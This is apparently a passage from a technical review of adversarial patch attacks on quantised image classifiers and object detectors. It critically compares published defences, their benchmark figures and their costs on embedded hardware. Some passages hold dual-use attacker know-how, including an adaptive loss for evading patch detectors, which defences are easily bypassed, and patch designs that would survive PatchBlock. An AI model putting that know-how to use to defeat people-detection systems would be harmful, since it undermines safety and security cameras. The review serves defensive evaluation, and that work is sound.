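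Other figures conflict more directly. The success rate of a 6 by 6 pixel LAVAN patch against the 2-bit VGG-19 is 77% in one table of the 2024 paper and 91% in another. In the second table, the rows for 6 by 6 and 10 by 10 patches are identical at every bit-width. Against the 8-bit ResNet-20, the small patch has a success rate of 84% and the larger one 58%, although a larger patch should do more damage.

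The GAP results changed between papers. In the 2024 paper, the success rates on VGG-16 were 39.7% at 8 bits, 48.7% at 4 bits and 40.7% at 2 bits, so the patch succeeded more often at 4 bits than at 8. *TriQDef* lists the same 4-bit and 2-bit figures under VGG-19, but gives 59.7% at 8 bits, so the success rate now falls steadily as precision drops. Guesmi and colleagues don't explain the change.

The 2024 paper lists ImageNet results for ResNet-34 and ResNet-18 under QAT, and the 2026 paper lists identical numbers for them under PTQ. The 2026 paper also has a row for MobileNetV2, which would be the most relevant to compact detectors because many of them use MobileNet backbones. However, the 2025 paper lists the same four figures as that row for DenseNet-121.

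The three papers are also not independent confirmations. Their main LAVAN results on CIFAR-10 agree to two decimal places, even though Guesmi and colleagues describe 50 rounds of training in the first two papers and 200 in the third. The finding that patches often still work at low precision is plausible and fits the mechanism, but the exact loss at any one bit-width is much less certain.

### Do the networks share a weakness?

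In 2024, Guesmi and colleagues explained the transfer by comparing the gradients of the full-precision and quantised networks. For patches, the cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.284 at 8 bits, 0.130 at 5 bits and 0.103 at 2 bits. For faint perturbations, it was 0.079 at 2 bits. By the earlier estimate, 55% of a patch's pixel changes push the quantised network's output in the intended direction at 2 bits, compared with 54% for faint perturbations. That difference is too small to explain why patches keep working.

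They also found a much smaller mean squared difference between the gradients for patches (0.011 at 2 bits) than for perturbations (0.215). But this measure depends on the size of the gradients, so halving both gradients reduces it to a quarter without bringing their directions any closer.

In the 2026 paper, the cosine similarity between the full-precision network's gradient and that of each quantised network is only 0.05 or 0.06. Guesmi and colleagues therefore treated each gradient as a picture and compared the edges in them, using histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). This method divides a picture into small cells, measures the strength of the edges in each direction within each cell, and joins the results into one list. The cosine similarity between these lists was between 0.80 and 0.82 for every pair of bit-widths. The researchers conclude that the gradients share a structure that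 the ordinary comparison misses, and that this structure lets patches transfer.

A similarity of 0.81 sounds high, but edge strengths can't be negative, which pushes the score up even for unrelated pictures. Suppose one cell has strengths of 3, 1, 2 and 2 in four directions and another has 1, 3, 2 and 2. The strongest direction in the first cell is the weakest in the second, yet their cosine similarity is

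(3·1 + 1·3 + 2·2 + 2·2) / (√18 · √18) = 14/18 = 0.78

If the average strength of 2 is subtracted from every value first, the similarity becomes −1, the lowest possible score.

Guesmi and colleagues' similarity score can't be interpreted because they give no baseline from unrelated images. Two long, unrelated lists of positive numbers with the same average and spread have an expected cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation divided by the average. With c = 0.48, this is 0.81. So if edge strengths vary by about half their average, gradients from unrelated images, such as a cat and a lorry, would score as high as gradients from the same image at two bit-widths.

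The HOG score also varies too little to explain why patches lose strength as precision falls. The ordinary cosine similarity between the 5-bit and 4-bit networks is 0.25, five times that between the full-precision and 2-bit networks, but the HOG scores for these pairs are 0.82 and 0.80.

Guesmi and colleagues made the same comparison for the feature maps inside the networks. In the first layer they examined, the HOG similarity between the full-precision and 4-bit versions was 0.73 on clean images and 0.72 on patched ones, so the two networks evidently process images in similar ways, with or without a patch. In the last layer examined, the overlap between edges rose from 0.37 on clean images to 0.45 on patched ones, which suggests that the patch leaves some of the same outlines in both networks. Their defence, which penalises both kinds of similarity during training, also lowered the patches'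 success rates.

The feature maps pictured in the 2024 paper fit the simpler explanation. Each of the first three convolutional layers has a bright spot at the patch's location at every bit-width, as expected if the activations there are many quantisation steps high. An ordinary high-contrast sticker might also leave a bright spot, so the pictures show that the signal survives rounding but not why it produces the wrong label.

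### A patch for a nano-drone

Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023), in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, attacked PULP-Frontnet, a network designed for an embedded device. It helps a very small drone follow a person by estimating the person's position from a 160 by 96 pixel image. It outputs a position and an angle instead of boxes and scores, so it is not a detector. The attacker mounts patches on a second drone to make the first one estimate the wrong position for the person and fly off course.

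Hanfeld and colleagues made some patches on the full-precision network and others on the quantised network, then tested them all on the quantised network. They loaded its stored integers into a floating-point model, so the test includes the rounded weights but not the chip's arithmetic. The error in the table is the distance between the position the network predicted and the false position the attacker wanted, so a lower error means a stronger attack.

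| How they optimised the patch | Error, made on full precision | Error, made on quantised |
|---|---|---|
| At fixed random positions | 0.401 | 0.162 |
| Patch and position in turn | 0.192 | 0.048 |
| Patch and position together | 0.052 | 0.046 |
| Together, then position refined | 0.053 | 0.051 |

The change of precision mattered little when the patch and its position were optimised together. With fixed positions, the full-precision patch had two and a half times the error of the one made on the quantised network, and when patch and position were optimised in turn, it had four times the error. Results for these two methods varied widely, so a few bad runs may account for part of the gap. Still, the same conversion can remove almost none of a patch's effect or most of it, depending on how the patch was made.

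An attacker who can download a detector can also avoid the loss by quantising it and optimising the patch on the quantised version. The quantisation ranges may differ from those in the target camera, but the rounding will be similar.

In flight tests, the patches had a modest effect. The victim drone was on average 0.57 metres from the attacker's planned path when it followed a person with no attacker present, and 0.34 metres when the attacker was present. The standard deviation was about 0.25 metres in both cases.

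### No patch test on an INT8 detector

There seems to be no published test of an adversarial patch on an INT8 detector running under TensorRT or LiteRT, or on an Edge TPU or Hailo chip, though a less visible one may exist. *PatchBlock* (2026) describes tests of AdvYOLO, a patch designed for YOLO detectors, on Jetson Orin and Orin Nano boards. Its description of the boards and attacks doesn't give the detectors' precision, and Jetsons can also run other precisions, so the tests may not have used INT8.

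The classifier results are a poor substitute for tests on detectors. Liu and colleagues found that a patch which fooled classifiers left Faster R-CNN's detections intact, so a patch that works on one task may not work on the other. The rest of this section is inference from how detectors work, not from measurements.

**The threshold makes borderline cases unpredictable.** Suppose rounding shifts an object's raw score by at most 0.2 in either direction. With a threshold of 0.25, this shift can change whether the object is detected only if the patch leaves its confidence between about 0.21 and 0.29. A patch that lowers the confidence to 0.05 hides the object at either precision.

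Printed patches often leave a detector with middling confidence scores. In a small trial in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), YOLOv5 detected bottles with a confidence above 0.90 before a printed patch was added. In four photographs with the patch, its top predictions were "chair" at 0.59, "tvmonitor" at 0.35, and "bottle" in the wrong place at 0.41 and 0.81. All four boxes pass a confidence threshold of 0.25, but only two pass a threshold of 0.5. If conversion to low precision lowered every score, it would act much like a higher threshold and could turn a wrong label into a missing object.

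**Rounding could restore a hidden detection before NMS.** To hide a pedestrian, a patch must push every candidate box below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.25, the patch leaves three candidates just below it, and rounding is equally likely to lift each one above the threshold or leave it below. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one box passes is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Neighbouring boxes share features, so their errors are partly correlated and the real chance would be lower. An attacker can guard against this by pushing the scores well below the threshold.

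**A faulty detection head could make a patch appear to succeed every time.** In the conversions that rounded every score to zero, the detector missed every object even without a patch, so comparing its output with hand-drawn boxes would give an attack success rate of 100%. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) avoids this, as Thys and colleagues did, by treating the detector's own output on clean images as the correct answer. Testing an INT8 detector this way requires clean output from the INT8 version, and a model that finds nothing on clean images can't be tested.

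**Distance from the object may matter more.** The large activations occur where the patch is, so a patch on a person's chest changes the features that the detector uses for that person. A patch in the corner of the image has to act through the deeper layers, and its effect on a distant object may be only a few quantisation steps in size. Quantisation might therefore weaken remote patches more than patches worn by a person.

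If a camera runs a public detector converted to 8 bits by PTQ, a worn patch that works comfortably at full precision will most likely still work. The 30-point drops in patch success on the two transformers are a reason for doubt, but patches still succeeded on about 60% of images there.

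## Can a patch be found and neutralised before it misleads the detector?

The strong colours and shapes that let a patch mislead a detector often make it stand out from the rest of the picture. Preprocessing defences search each frame for a region that looks unnatural, erase or blur it, and pass the repaired frame to the detector. Unlike some other defences, they don't require retraining the detector, so an owner can add them to a camera that already runs a quantised model. However, the camera has to do extra work on every frame, and a preprocessing defence may erase a real object or part of the scene.

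### What gives a patch away

Local gradients smoothing (LGS), from 2019, measures how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. (These image gradients are unrelated to the loss gradients that attackers use.) Suppose four neighbouring pixels on a grey coat have values of 100, 102, 101 and 103, and four on a patch have values of 20, 210, 60 and 190. The steps between neighbours are at most 2 on the coat and at least 130 on the patch. LGS finds areas full of large steps and smooths them, which fades the patch's pattern but doesn't change the coat. But leaves and striped shirts also have large steps, so LGS may smooth them too. It may also miss patches made with a total-variation penalty, like the one by Thys and colleagues, because they have smaller steps.

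Jedi (2023) measures entropy, which is high when a region contains many different brightness values in similar amounts:

H = −Σ p(v) · log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of pixels in a small window with brightness v. A blank wall with a single brightness value has an entropy of 0 bits. Four equally common values give 2 bits, and 256 give 8. Jedi marks the windows with high entropy, then extends the marks over the whole patch using an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds an image. Finally, it fills the area with colours from the surrounding pixels.

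Segment and Complete (SAC, 2022) learns from examples what patches look like. Its segmentation network, a U-Net, labels every pixel as patch or not patch. SAC then completes the marked area to a full patch shape and removes it. It can recognise patterns that no simple rule describes, but it may miss a patch unlike those in its training images.

NutNet (2024) trains an autoencoder to rebuild only clean image blocks. The autoencoder badly distorts patches, so NutNet masks the blocks where the reconstruction error is large. PAD (2024) uses the Segment Anything Model, a large general-purpose segmentation network, to find regions that don't fit their surroundings. NAPGuard (2024) runs a second detector that draws boxes around patches.

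### PatchBlock, step by step

*PatchBlock* describes a defence that treats patches as statistical outliers and needs no examples of them. ODDR, an earlier method from the same group, also combines outlier detection with a simplified reconstruction of the suspicious regions. PatchBlock is worth examining more closely because the team timed it on embedded boards.

It first moves a window 50 pixels wide across the frame and cuts out a chunk at each position. Smaller chunks would locate a patch more precisely, but there would be more of them to process.

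The software then calculates the mutual information between each chunk and its neighbours:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))]

Here p(x, y) is how often brightness x in the chunk occurs together with brightness y in a neighbour. If the two are unrelated, p(x, y) equals p(x) · p(y), so every logarithm is zero, and so is the sum. If both regions are half black and half white and always match, the sum is 1 bit. In the team's example images, chunks that overlapped a patch had unusually high values. Comparing each chunk only with its neighbours, rather than the whole image, cut this calculation from about 250 to 60 milliseconds on a laptop.

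An isolation forest picks out the unusual chunks. Each of its many decision trees keeps splitting the chunks into two groups, and an unusual chunk ends up alone after fewer splits. For example, if the values are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9, a random cut between 2 and 9 has a 5/7 (71%) chance of falling between 4 and 9, which isolates the 9 immediately. PatchBlock speeds this up by choosing cuts that leave a wide gap between the averages of the two groups relative to the spread within them. It treats about 1% of the chunks as outliers.

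Finally, PatchBlock compresses those chunks by singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD expresses a block of pixels as a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength. The team found that keeping 85 to 90% of the information worked best. If five patterns have strengths of 60, 20, 10, 6 and 4, the first three make up 90% of the total, so PatchBlock keeps those and drops the other two. This removes the fine texture but keeps the broad light and dark areas.

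This design has two weaknesses. PatchBlock compresses a fixed share of the chunks, so it alters even frames that contain no patch. The compression also leaves some bold designs unchanged. For example, SVD represents plain vertical stripes as a single pattern, so dropping the weaker patterns has no effect on them. An attacker who knew about PatchBlock could search for an effective patch among such simple designs.

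### Thirteen out of fourteen?

The team tested PatchBlock on YOLOv4 with 416-pixel images and the patch by Thys and colleagues. On INRIA, performance fell from 100% to 14.28% with the patch and recovered to 92.86% with PatchBlock. On CASIA, a dataset for recognising people by their walk, it fell to 17.07% and recovered to 100%.

These percentages look like counts from a very small test. Two out of 14 is 14.28% when truncated, 13 out of 14 is 92.86%, and 7 out of 41 is 17.07%. *PatchBlock* gives no sample size for the detector tests. The 92.86% cannot be a simple count over all 288 INRIA test images that show people, because 267 successes would give 92.71% and 268 would give 93.06%. The results may not be simple counts, since the paper labels those without PatchBlock "accuracy" and those with it "average precision".

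If the sample was 14, the 95% confidence interval for the recovered performance runs from about 69% to 99%. The test would then show that PatchBlock often works against this patch, but not whether it fails one time in three or one time in a hundred. There is also no result for clean images, which matters because PatchBlock alters them too.

The tests on image classifiers used 1,000 random ImageNet images each. On a Jetson Orin Nano, the toaster-type patch cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 78.6% to 3.1%, and PatchBlock raised it to 66.0%. With the LAVAN patch, a vision transformer recovered to 83.2% on the Orin Nano but only 72.9% on the larger Orin. One of these two figures looks wrong, because the team used the same settings on every device and attributes differences of about one point to the random choice of images.

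The detector results cover only ordinary patches. An earlier version of *PatchBlock* assumes the attacker knows the "defense strategy", while the conference version assumes the attacker knows the model architecture and "other details". Neither version reports an attack designed to get past PatchBlock or a test on a quantised detector.

### Forty-two frames for one

PatchBlock runs on the device's CPU while the detector runs on the GPU. The table shows how long PatchBlock alone took per INRIA image and how many frames a camera recording 30 frames per second captures in that time.

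| Device | Processor cores | PatchBlock time | Frames recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop (Lambda Tensorbook) | 8 | 0.33 s | 10 |
| Jetson Orin | 12 | 0.78 s | 23 |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 6 | 1.38 s | 42 |

The team calls these times feasible for real-time use. That may be true for a camera watching a corridor, where a person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves about 2 metres in 1.38 seconds, but a car at 50 kilometres per hour moves 19 metres in that time.

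Running the two processors in parallel helps less than the team suggests, because the slower stage, PatchBlock, limits throughput. In the classifier tests on the Orin Nano, ResNet-50 took 0.07 seconds per image and PatchBlock took 0.32, so a device that could label 14 images a second would label only about 3. The team processes images in batches of two to four to reduce idle time. Even if the Orin Nano could handle four detector frames at once without slowing down, it would process about three frames a second.

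PatchBlock is still faster than its closest rivals in the team's own comparison, taking 0.317 seconds per image against 0.431 for ODDR and 1.133 for Jedi. PatchBlock's figure matches its classifier time on the Orin Nano, so the comparison probably used 224-pixel images and understates the time for detector frames. PatchBlock used 15.8 joules per batch, compared with 20.6 for ODDR and 48.9 for Jedi. Sensors in the laptop measured the energy, so these figures can't be used to estimate the battery life of a drone with a Jetson.

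### Nine defences against the same patches

Teams that propose a defence usually pick their own patches and detectors, which makes their results hard to compare. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, built a common test around pedestrian detection. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, and applied each patch to 1,000 images of 416 by 416 pixels from INRIA and COCO. The attacks assumed full access to the detectors. They did not describe any of the detectors as quantised.

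The table shows AP for people at an IoU threshold of 0.5, averaged over the detectors. The last column gives the lowest AP for any patch on any detector. Three of these defences are new here. Adyolo trains the detector to recognise an extra class, "patch". Zmask looks for unusually strong activations inside the network, and DIFFender uses an image-generating diffusion model to find and repaint the patch.

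| Defence | Clean images | Patched, average | Patched, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 30.7 | – |
| NutNet | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 92.7 | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | 86.6 | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Adyolo | 92.7 | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | 87.9 | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask | 91.0 | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | 86.6 | 56.2 | 12.0 |

In the tests reported in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard did best, but PAD took about 30 seconds per image. SAC was the fastest. LGS might do worse in use than in these tests, because the researchers blacked out the regions it found instead of smoothing them. According to the paper's supplement, LGS's own smoothing isn't enough to remove most current patches.

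The defences probably improve AP by less than the table suggests. Zheng and colleagues also list results for five attacks separately, two of which make natural-looking patches. Undefended AP averages 51.9 across these five attacks, not the 30.7 in the table, while the averages with NutNet and SAC are almost the same as in the table. The undefended baseline therefore seems to leave out the natural-looking patches, while the defended results include them. Over the same five attacks, NutNet improves AP by 25 points instead of 46, and SAC by 9 instead of 30.

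NAPGuard located the patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet. Removing part of a pattern may be enough to break it, so a defence doesn't have to find every pixel. Even a perfect mask can't restore the part of the person behind the patch. Larger patches were easier to find, but people wearing them were harder to detect after the defence removed the patch.

The colour of the mask made little difference, although black did slightly better than grey. Bayer and colleagues found that grey can itself disturb a detector.

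For the physical test, Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres. Defences that did well in digital tests generally did well here too, except PAD, which often misidentified people as patches and erased them. But the supplement to *AntiStyler* (2026), which presents a newer defence, reports worse results on Superstore, another set of real photographs. The existing defences it compared did not improve detection under attack, and they made detection worse on clean images.

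### A dog on the jumper

Natural-looking patches are made with an image generator to look like, for example, a picture of a dog. The next table gives the AP for people under two of these patches, GNAP and DM-NAP, and under two conspicuous ones, T-SEA and the patch by Thys and colleagues.

| Patch | No defence | SAC | PAD | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.6 | 48.8 | 73.6 | 79.2 | 68.0 |
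| Thys and colleagues | 33.9 | 52.4 | 68.4 | 74.4 | 72.3 |
| GNAP (dog) | 73.5 | 73.5 | 83.2 | 81.3 | 80.5 |
| DM-NAP (dog) | 71.2 | 71.4 | 84.6 | 74.0 | 81.3 |

SAC's mask overlapped the GNAP patch by less than 0.1%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that natural-looking patches are harder to defend against. However, these patches are also much weaker attacks. An attacker facing SAC would do better with the T-SEA patch, which leaves AP at 48.8 even after SAC has removed what it can find, than with the GNAP patch, which goes almost undetected but leaves AP at 73.5. Disguise helps the attacker only against a defence that reliably removes conspicuous patches. With NAPGuard, DM-NAP left the lowest AP of the four patches, by a small margin.

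Earlier researchers thought defences missed natural-looking patches because the patches' fine, high-frequency detail blends into the background. But Zheng and colleagues found little difference in such detail between natural-looking and conspicuous patches. They also compared the patches using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart sets of images are in the features a neural network extracts from them. The conspicuous patches resembled one another, while the natural-looking ones lay further apart. On this view, a trained defence misses the dog patches because they are unlike its training examples.

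Results from retraining the defences on a wider range of patches support this explanation. AP with NAPGuard under DM-NAP rose from 71.4 to 85.7. AP with SAC rose from 4.2 to 71.3 under AdvCloak, a patch the team kept out of the training set. Adyolo barely benefited, rising from 18.3 to 22.4. The average gain over all the tests was 15.1 points, or 12.5 without SAC's result on AdvCloak. Wider training evidently helps, but may still leave the detector vulnerable to some patches.

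### When the attacker knows about the defence

In all of these tests, the attacker prepared the patch without considering the defence. An adaptive attacker includes it in the optimisation, for example by minimising

L_det(P) + λ · L_found(P)

where L_det is the usual detection loss, L_found is high when the defence notices patch P, and λ sets the balance between the two. Against LGS, L_found can be a smoothness penalty such as total variation. Against a neural network such as NAPGuard, the attacker can use that network's own output and follow its gradients.

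Zheng and colleagues attacked the defences in this way and found that adaptive patches could largely bypass most of them. SAC and LGS were easy to bypass. NutNet was affected more than DIFFender. PAD was largely unaffected, and Jedi and Zmask were also relatively robust.

Jedi may resist adaptive attacks because a patch needs low entropy to evade it. Such a patch has fewer distinct colours and shapes to mislead the detector with, so the attack is weaker. Evading Zmask may also weaken a patch, because patches work partly by producing strong activations. However, both defences were among the weakest against ordinary patches, so an attacker has little need to adapt.

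The result for PAD is less convincing. The team couldn't trace gradients through PAD's segmentation model, so they only required the patch to blend in with its surroundings. The attack may have failed because it lacked a usable gradient, as with the quantised classifiers that seemed to resist gradient attacks. A stronger test would use an attack that doesn't need gradients, or train the patch on a similar model that supplies them.

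DIFFender resists attack because its diffusion model produces a slightly different repair each time. An attacker can still average over many runs, as patch makers already do over random angles and lighting, but this takes longer.

### A guarantee for some objects

Certified defences come with a proof that no patch within stated limits can cause a stated failure. DetectorGuard, which Xiang and Mittal published in 2021, was the first such defence for detectors. It runs a second network that classifies small regions separately, so a patch can corrupt only some of its outputs. If this network finds signs of an object where the detector has drawn no box, DetectorGuard raises an alert. The system is guaranteed to either detect a certified object or raise an alert, but an alert doesn't give a drone the object's location.

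DetectorGuard's guarantee covers few objects. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) puts the certified share at about 30% of the objects in PASCAL VOC and 10% of those in COCO. These figures are for a single patch that covers 1% of the image (64 by 64 pixels in a 640-pixel frame) and lies far from the object, an easier case than a patch worn on the chest.

Their own defence, ObjectSeeker, covers large parts of the image before running the detector. It draws k evenly spaced vertical lines and k horizontal ones. For each line, it blacks out one side of the image and runs the detector on the other, then does the reverse. Some of these masks will cover the patch completely, whatever its shape, size and position. If one of those masks leaves enough of the object visible, the detector can find it without any influence from the patch.

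Suppose a person fills a box 100 pixels wide and 300 pixels tall and wears a patch on the chest. A mask that covers everything above the waist leaves only the legs visible, which are 160 pixels tall. If the detector recognises the legs as a person, it draws a box with an area of 100 × 160 = 16,000 pixels.

ObjectSeeker then has to remove duplicates, because it may find the same person in dozens of masked images. It deletes a box from a masked image if a box of the same class from the unmasked image covers more than a share τ of it. An attacker could try to exploit this by creating a false box that gets the leg box deleted. With τ = 0.6, the false box would have to cover more than 0.6 × 16,000 = 9,600 pixels of the person's legs. That is 32% of the person's box, so the final output would still contain a "person" box over at least 32% of the person. If the leg box also included some background,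 the guaranteed overlap would be smaller:

guaranteed overlap = (τ · |b_m| − |b_m outside b_gt|) / |b_gt|

Here b_m is the box from the masked image, b_gt is the true box, and the bars denote area. The tester checks every possible patch position on a set of labelled images. An object counts as certified if, for each position, some mask covers the patch and yields a box whose guaranteed overlap exceeds a chosen limit.

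This guarantee is enough for an intruder alarm but doesn't ensure an accurate box. A false box around the whole frame would cover the person and satisfy the definition. The proof covers attacks that hide objects but not attacks that make the detector report objects that aren't there, and its main version assumes a single patch.

Using YOLOR and Mask R-CNN, Xiang and colleagues certified two to six times as many objects as DetectorGuard, a gain of roughly 10 to 40 percentage points, and lost about 1% of performance on clean images. The improvement is large, but tripling a rate of 10%, for example, would still leave 70% of objects without a guarantee.

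The method does not depend on a particular detector, so it would also work with an INT8 model. The owner would have to repeat the certification on that model, because a detector weakened by quantisation might no longer recognise a person from the legs alone. Processing time is a bigger obstacle. Zheng and colleagues used 30 lines in each direction, which requires the detector to process 120 masked images and the original. At 19 milliseconds per image, the time measured earlier for YOLOv5s on a Jetson Orin NX, this takes 2.3 seconds per frame.

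Certified defences also protect less well against the patches that attackers use today. In tests on YOLOv3 with one T-SEA patch per image, Zheng and colleagues measured an AP of 69.2 for ObjectSeeker and 68.5 for DetectorGuard, compared with 87.4 for NutNet and 32.2 without a defence. An adaptive attack could lower NutNet's figure, but not the share of objects that a certified defence has proved safe.

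### What each defence costs

The ranking of defences depends on the test. *AntiStyler* compared them on COCO objects of all classes, not just people, and excluded images where a black square did as much harm as the patch. The 2017 patch by Brown and colleagues reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to 16.6. NutNet, which ranked first among the nine defences above, raised it only to 21.4 and lowered mAP on clean images from 51.6 to 42.4.

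AntiStyler reached 32.5 without any loss on clean images. It alters the image to make its texture less like random noise, and masks the pixels that change most. These results come from its developers, and they are weaker for YOLO11, one of the more recent detectors tested and the closest to those on current embedded devices. AntiStyler lowered YOLO11's score by one to three points against three of the four natural-looking patches.

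Figures in the table below come from this comparison unless another source is given. The mAP figures are for Faster R-CNN under the Brown patch, and the added time is the total minus the detector's own 43 milliseconds. The team doesn't name the hardware, but a machine that runs Faster R-CNN that fast is probably far more powerful than a small camera. NutNet's time of 2 milliseconds therefore needs to be measured again on the target device, as does the accuracy of any learned defence that has to be quantised for an integer-only chip.

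| Defence | Protection | Added time per image | Hardware | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | mAP 26.8 | 0.67 s | Not named | Yes, easily bypassed |
| Jedi | Person AP 58.9 in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues | 1.13 s, from *PatchBlock* | Probably Jetson Orin Nano | Yes, held up fairly well |
| SAC | mAP 22.7 | 0.035 s | Not named | Yes, easily bypassed |
| NAPGuard | mAP 27.0 | 0.34 s | Not named | Yes, weakened |
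| PAD | mAP 27.2 | 55 s | Not named | Yes, little effect, but without PAD's gradients |
| NutNet | mAP 21.4 | 0.002 s | Not named | Yes, weakened more than DIFFender |
| DIFFender | mAP 19.4 | 7.6 s | Not named | Yes, weakened less than NutNet |
| AntiStyler | mAP 32.5 | 0.05 s | Not named | Yes, with three levels of attacker knowledge |
| PatchBlock | From 14% to 93% on INRIA, possibly 14 cases | 0.78 s and 1.38 s | Jetson Orin and Orin Nano | None reported |
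| DetectorGuard | Certified for about 30% of VOC and 10% of COCO objects, distant patch | One extra network | – | Covered by the proof |
| ObjectSeeker | mAP 31.0; certified for 2 to 6 times as many objects as DetectorGuard | 4.1 s | Not named | Covered by the proof |

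## Can a network be trained to resist patches at low precision?

The preprocessing defences above add work to every frame. A defence built into training needs extra computation only once, on a data-centre GPU, and does not change the size or speed of the network the camera runs. This suits small devices, which have little processing time to spare.

### Patches in the training set

Adversarial training, the method behind Underload, can also prepare a detector for patches. The aim is to find the weights θ that solve

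min over θ of E over x of [max over δ of L(θ, x + M ⊙ δ, y)]

Here y is the correct set of boxes, L is the detector's loss, and M is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, so the change δ affects only the patch. The inner maximisation searches for the most harmful patch, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to withstand it. The method is slow because the patch has to be updated as the weights change. If each patch takes ten gradient steps, one training step takes about eleven passes through the network instead of one. *IPG* (2025) adds that training on patches of many sizes and shapes considerably lengthens both patch generation and training.

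Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial YOLO*, tried a simple form of adversarial training on YOLOv2 at full precision. They made patches using the method of Thys and colleagues, retrained the detector on images that contained them, attacked the new detector with fresh patches, and repeated the cycle three times.

They then used the collected patches to train Ad-YOLO (listed as Adyolo in the benchmark above), a detector with an extra "patch" class. YOLOv2 outputs 25 numbers for each candidate box and Ad-YOLO outputs 26, so the extra computation is negligible. The training labels mark both the person and the patch, so the detector learns to report a person who is wearing one.

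Ad-YOLO lost little accuracy on clean images, with its mAP on PASCAL VOC falling from 73.05 to 72.35. Ji and colleagues also say that training it takes no more compute than normal, but that excludes the compute used to make the patches. Training each detector took four days on four GPUs, and making each patch took one day on one GPU. The four detectors used to make patches, the 20 patch runs and Ad-YOLO add up to about 100 GPU-days. Another team could reuse the patches, but would then be training against a fixed, public set.

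### Why Ad-YOLO scored 80 in one test and 39 in another

In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) retested Ad-YOLO alongside their own method. The table gives the AP for people on INRIA at full precision. In both papers, the attacker had full access to the defended detector.

| Training | Tested by | Clean images | Patched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ji and colleagues | 88.0 | 33.9 |
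| On patches, three rounds | Ji and colleagues | 86.4–87.5 | 56.4–61.7 |
| Ad-YOLO | Ji and colleagues | 86.6 | 80.3 |
| Ordinary | Li and colleagues | 96.2 | 37.3 |
| Ad-YOLO | Li and colleagues | 90.0 | 39.0 |
| On patches only | Li and colleagues | – | 35.4 |
| On faint perturbations only | Li and colleagues | 95.9 | 56.1 |
| PBCAT | Li and colleagues | 95.4 | 77.6 |

In the second test, Ad-YOLO did barely better than a detector with no defence. Li and colleagues built their comparison around Faster R-CNN, not YOLOv2, which may explain part of the difference. The first attack may also have been poorly designed, because Ji and colleagues made it lower the objectness score. Against Ad-YOLO, such an attack is also optimised to hide the box around the patch, although the attacker only needs to hide the person. A loss that targeted only the "person" boxes might have worked better.

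The results for plain patch training also conflict. Ji and colleagues trained with patches from the same attack they later tested, which gave their detectors an advantage. Li and colleagues trained on general objects in COCO, using squares that don't look like the test patches, and found that patch training alone gave no protection.

PBCAT adds to patch training by perturbing every pixel of the training image by up to 4 brightness levels, on top of the patch, and by using gradients to choose where the patch goes. It first picks a random position for a square within each object's box, because the detector could learn to work out the box from a patch in a fixed position. It then divides the square into 64 tiles and keeps the half with the largest gradients, where a change harms detection most. The perturbations raised AP under attack from 35.4 to 72.8, and the choice of tiles raised it to 77.6.

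To save time, PBCAT computes the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the attack in one backward pass. Li and colleagues say this makes it take about as long as ordinary training.

PBCAT also helped against clothes covered entirely in an adversarial pattern, although its training had not included them. It raised AP under one such attack from 0.2 to 60.2. With the single-stage detector FCOS, however, it raised AP under the patch attack only from 53.9 to 58.0. The paper emphasises that this is 28 points higher than with training on faint perturbations, but that training left FCOS with a lower AP than no defence. Larger training patches can also reduce robustness. AP under attack fell from 80.4 to 63.4 when the side of the square grew from about 42% to 57% of the box's diagonal. Li and colleagues suspect that the network lacks the capacity to learn from such images, in which the patch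 may hide the whole object. If so, the problem could be worse for a nano detector. They did not test any YOLO or quantised models.

### When the patch comes from another precision

Guesmi and colleagues tested patch training on quantised classifiers. The table gives the success rates of LAVAN patches in per cent. Both quantised networks use 8 bits.

| Patch | Training | Full precision | QAT | PTQ |
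|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, familiar | Ordinary | 88.2 | 81.6 | 85.2 |
| 8 × 8, familiar | On patches | 40.4 | 40.6 | 45.4 |
| 8 × 8, made at 4 bits | Ordinary | 89.9 | 83.4 | 86.8 |
| 8 × 8, made at 4 bits | On patches | 62.1 | 71.4 | 75.2 |
| 10 × 10, made at 2 bits | Ordinary | 91.2 | 85.6 | 87.9 |
| 10 × 10, made at 2 bits | On patches | 65.3 | 78.3 | 81.1 |

Patch training cut the success rate of familiar 8 by 8 patches on the QAT network by 41 points, but it cut the rate for patches made at 4 bits by only 12 points. Guesmi and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the change of precision, which they call quantisation shift.

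That may be only part of the reason. The full-precision network also did much worse against the 4-bit patches than against familiar ones, dropping 22 points compared with 31 for the QAT network. Some of the loss could simply come from the patches being new. The experiment had no control for this, such as a new patch made at the same precision as the familiar ones.

When quantisation happens also matters. In a separate test with faint perturbations, an ordinary classifier lost 7.5 points of clean accuracy under PTQ, while an adversarially trained one lost 13.0. Training a robust network first and then converting it may therefore sacrifice more clean accuracy than converting an ordinary one. Li et al. (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, attribute contradictory findings in this literature to whether a study included robust training and at which stage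 of quantisation.
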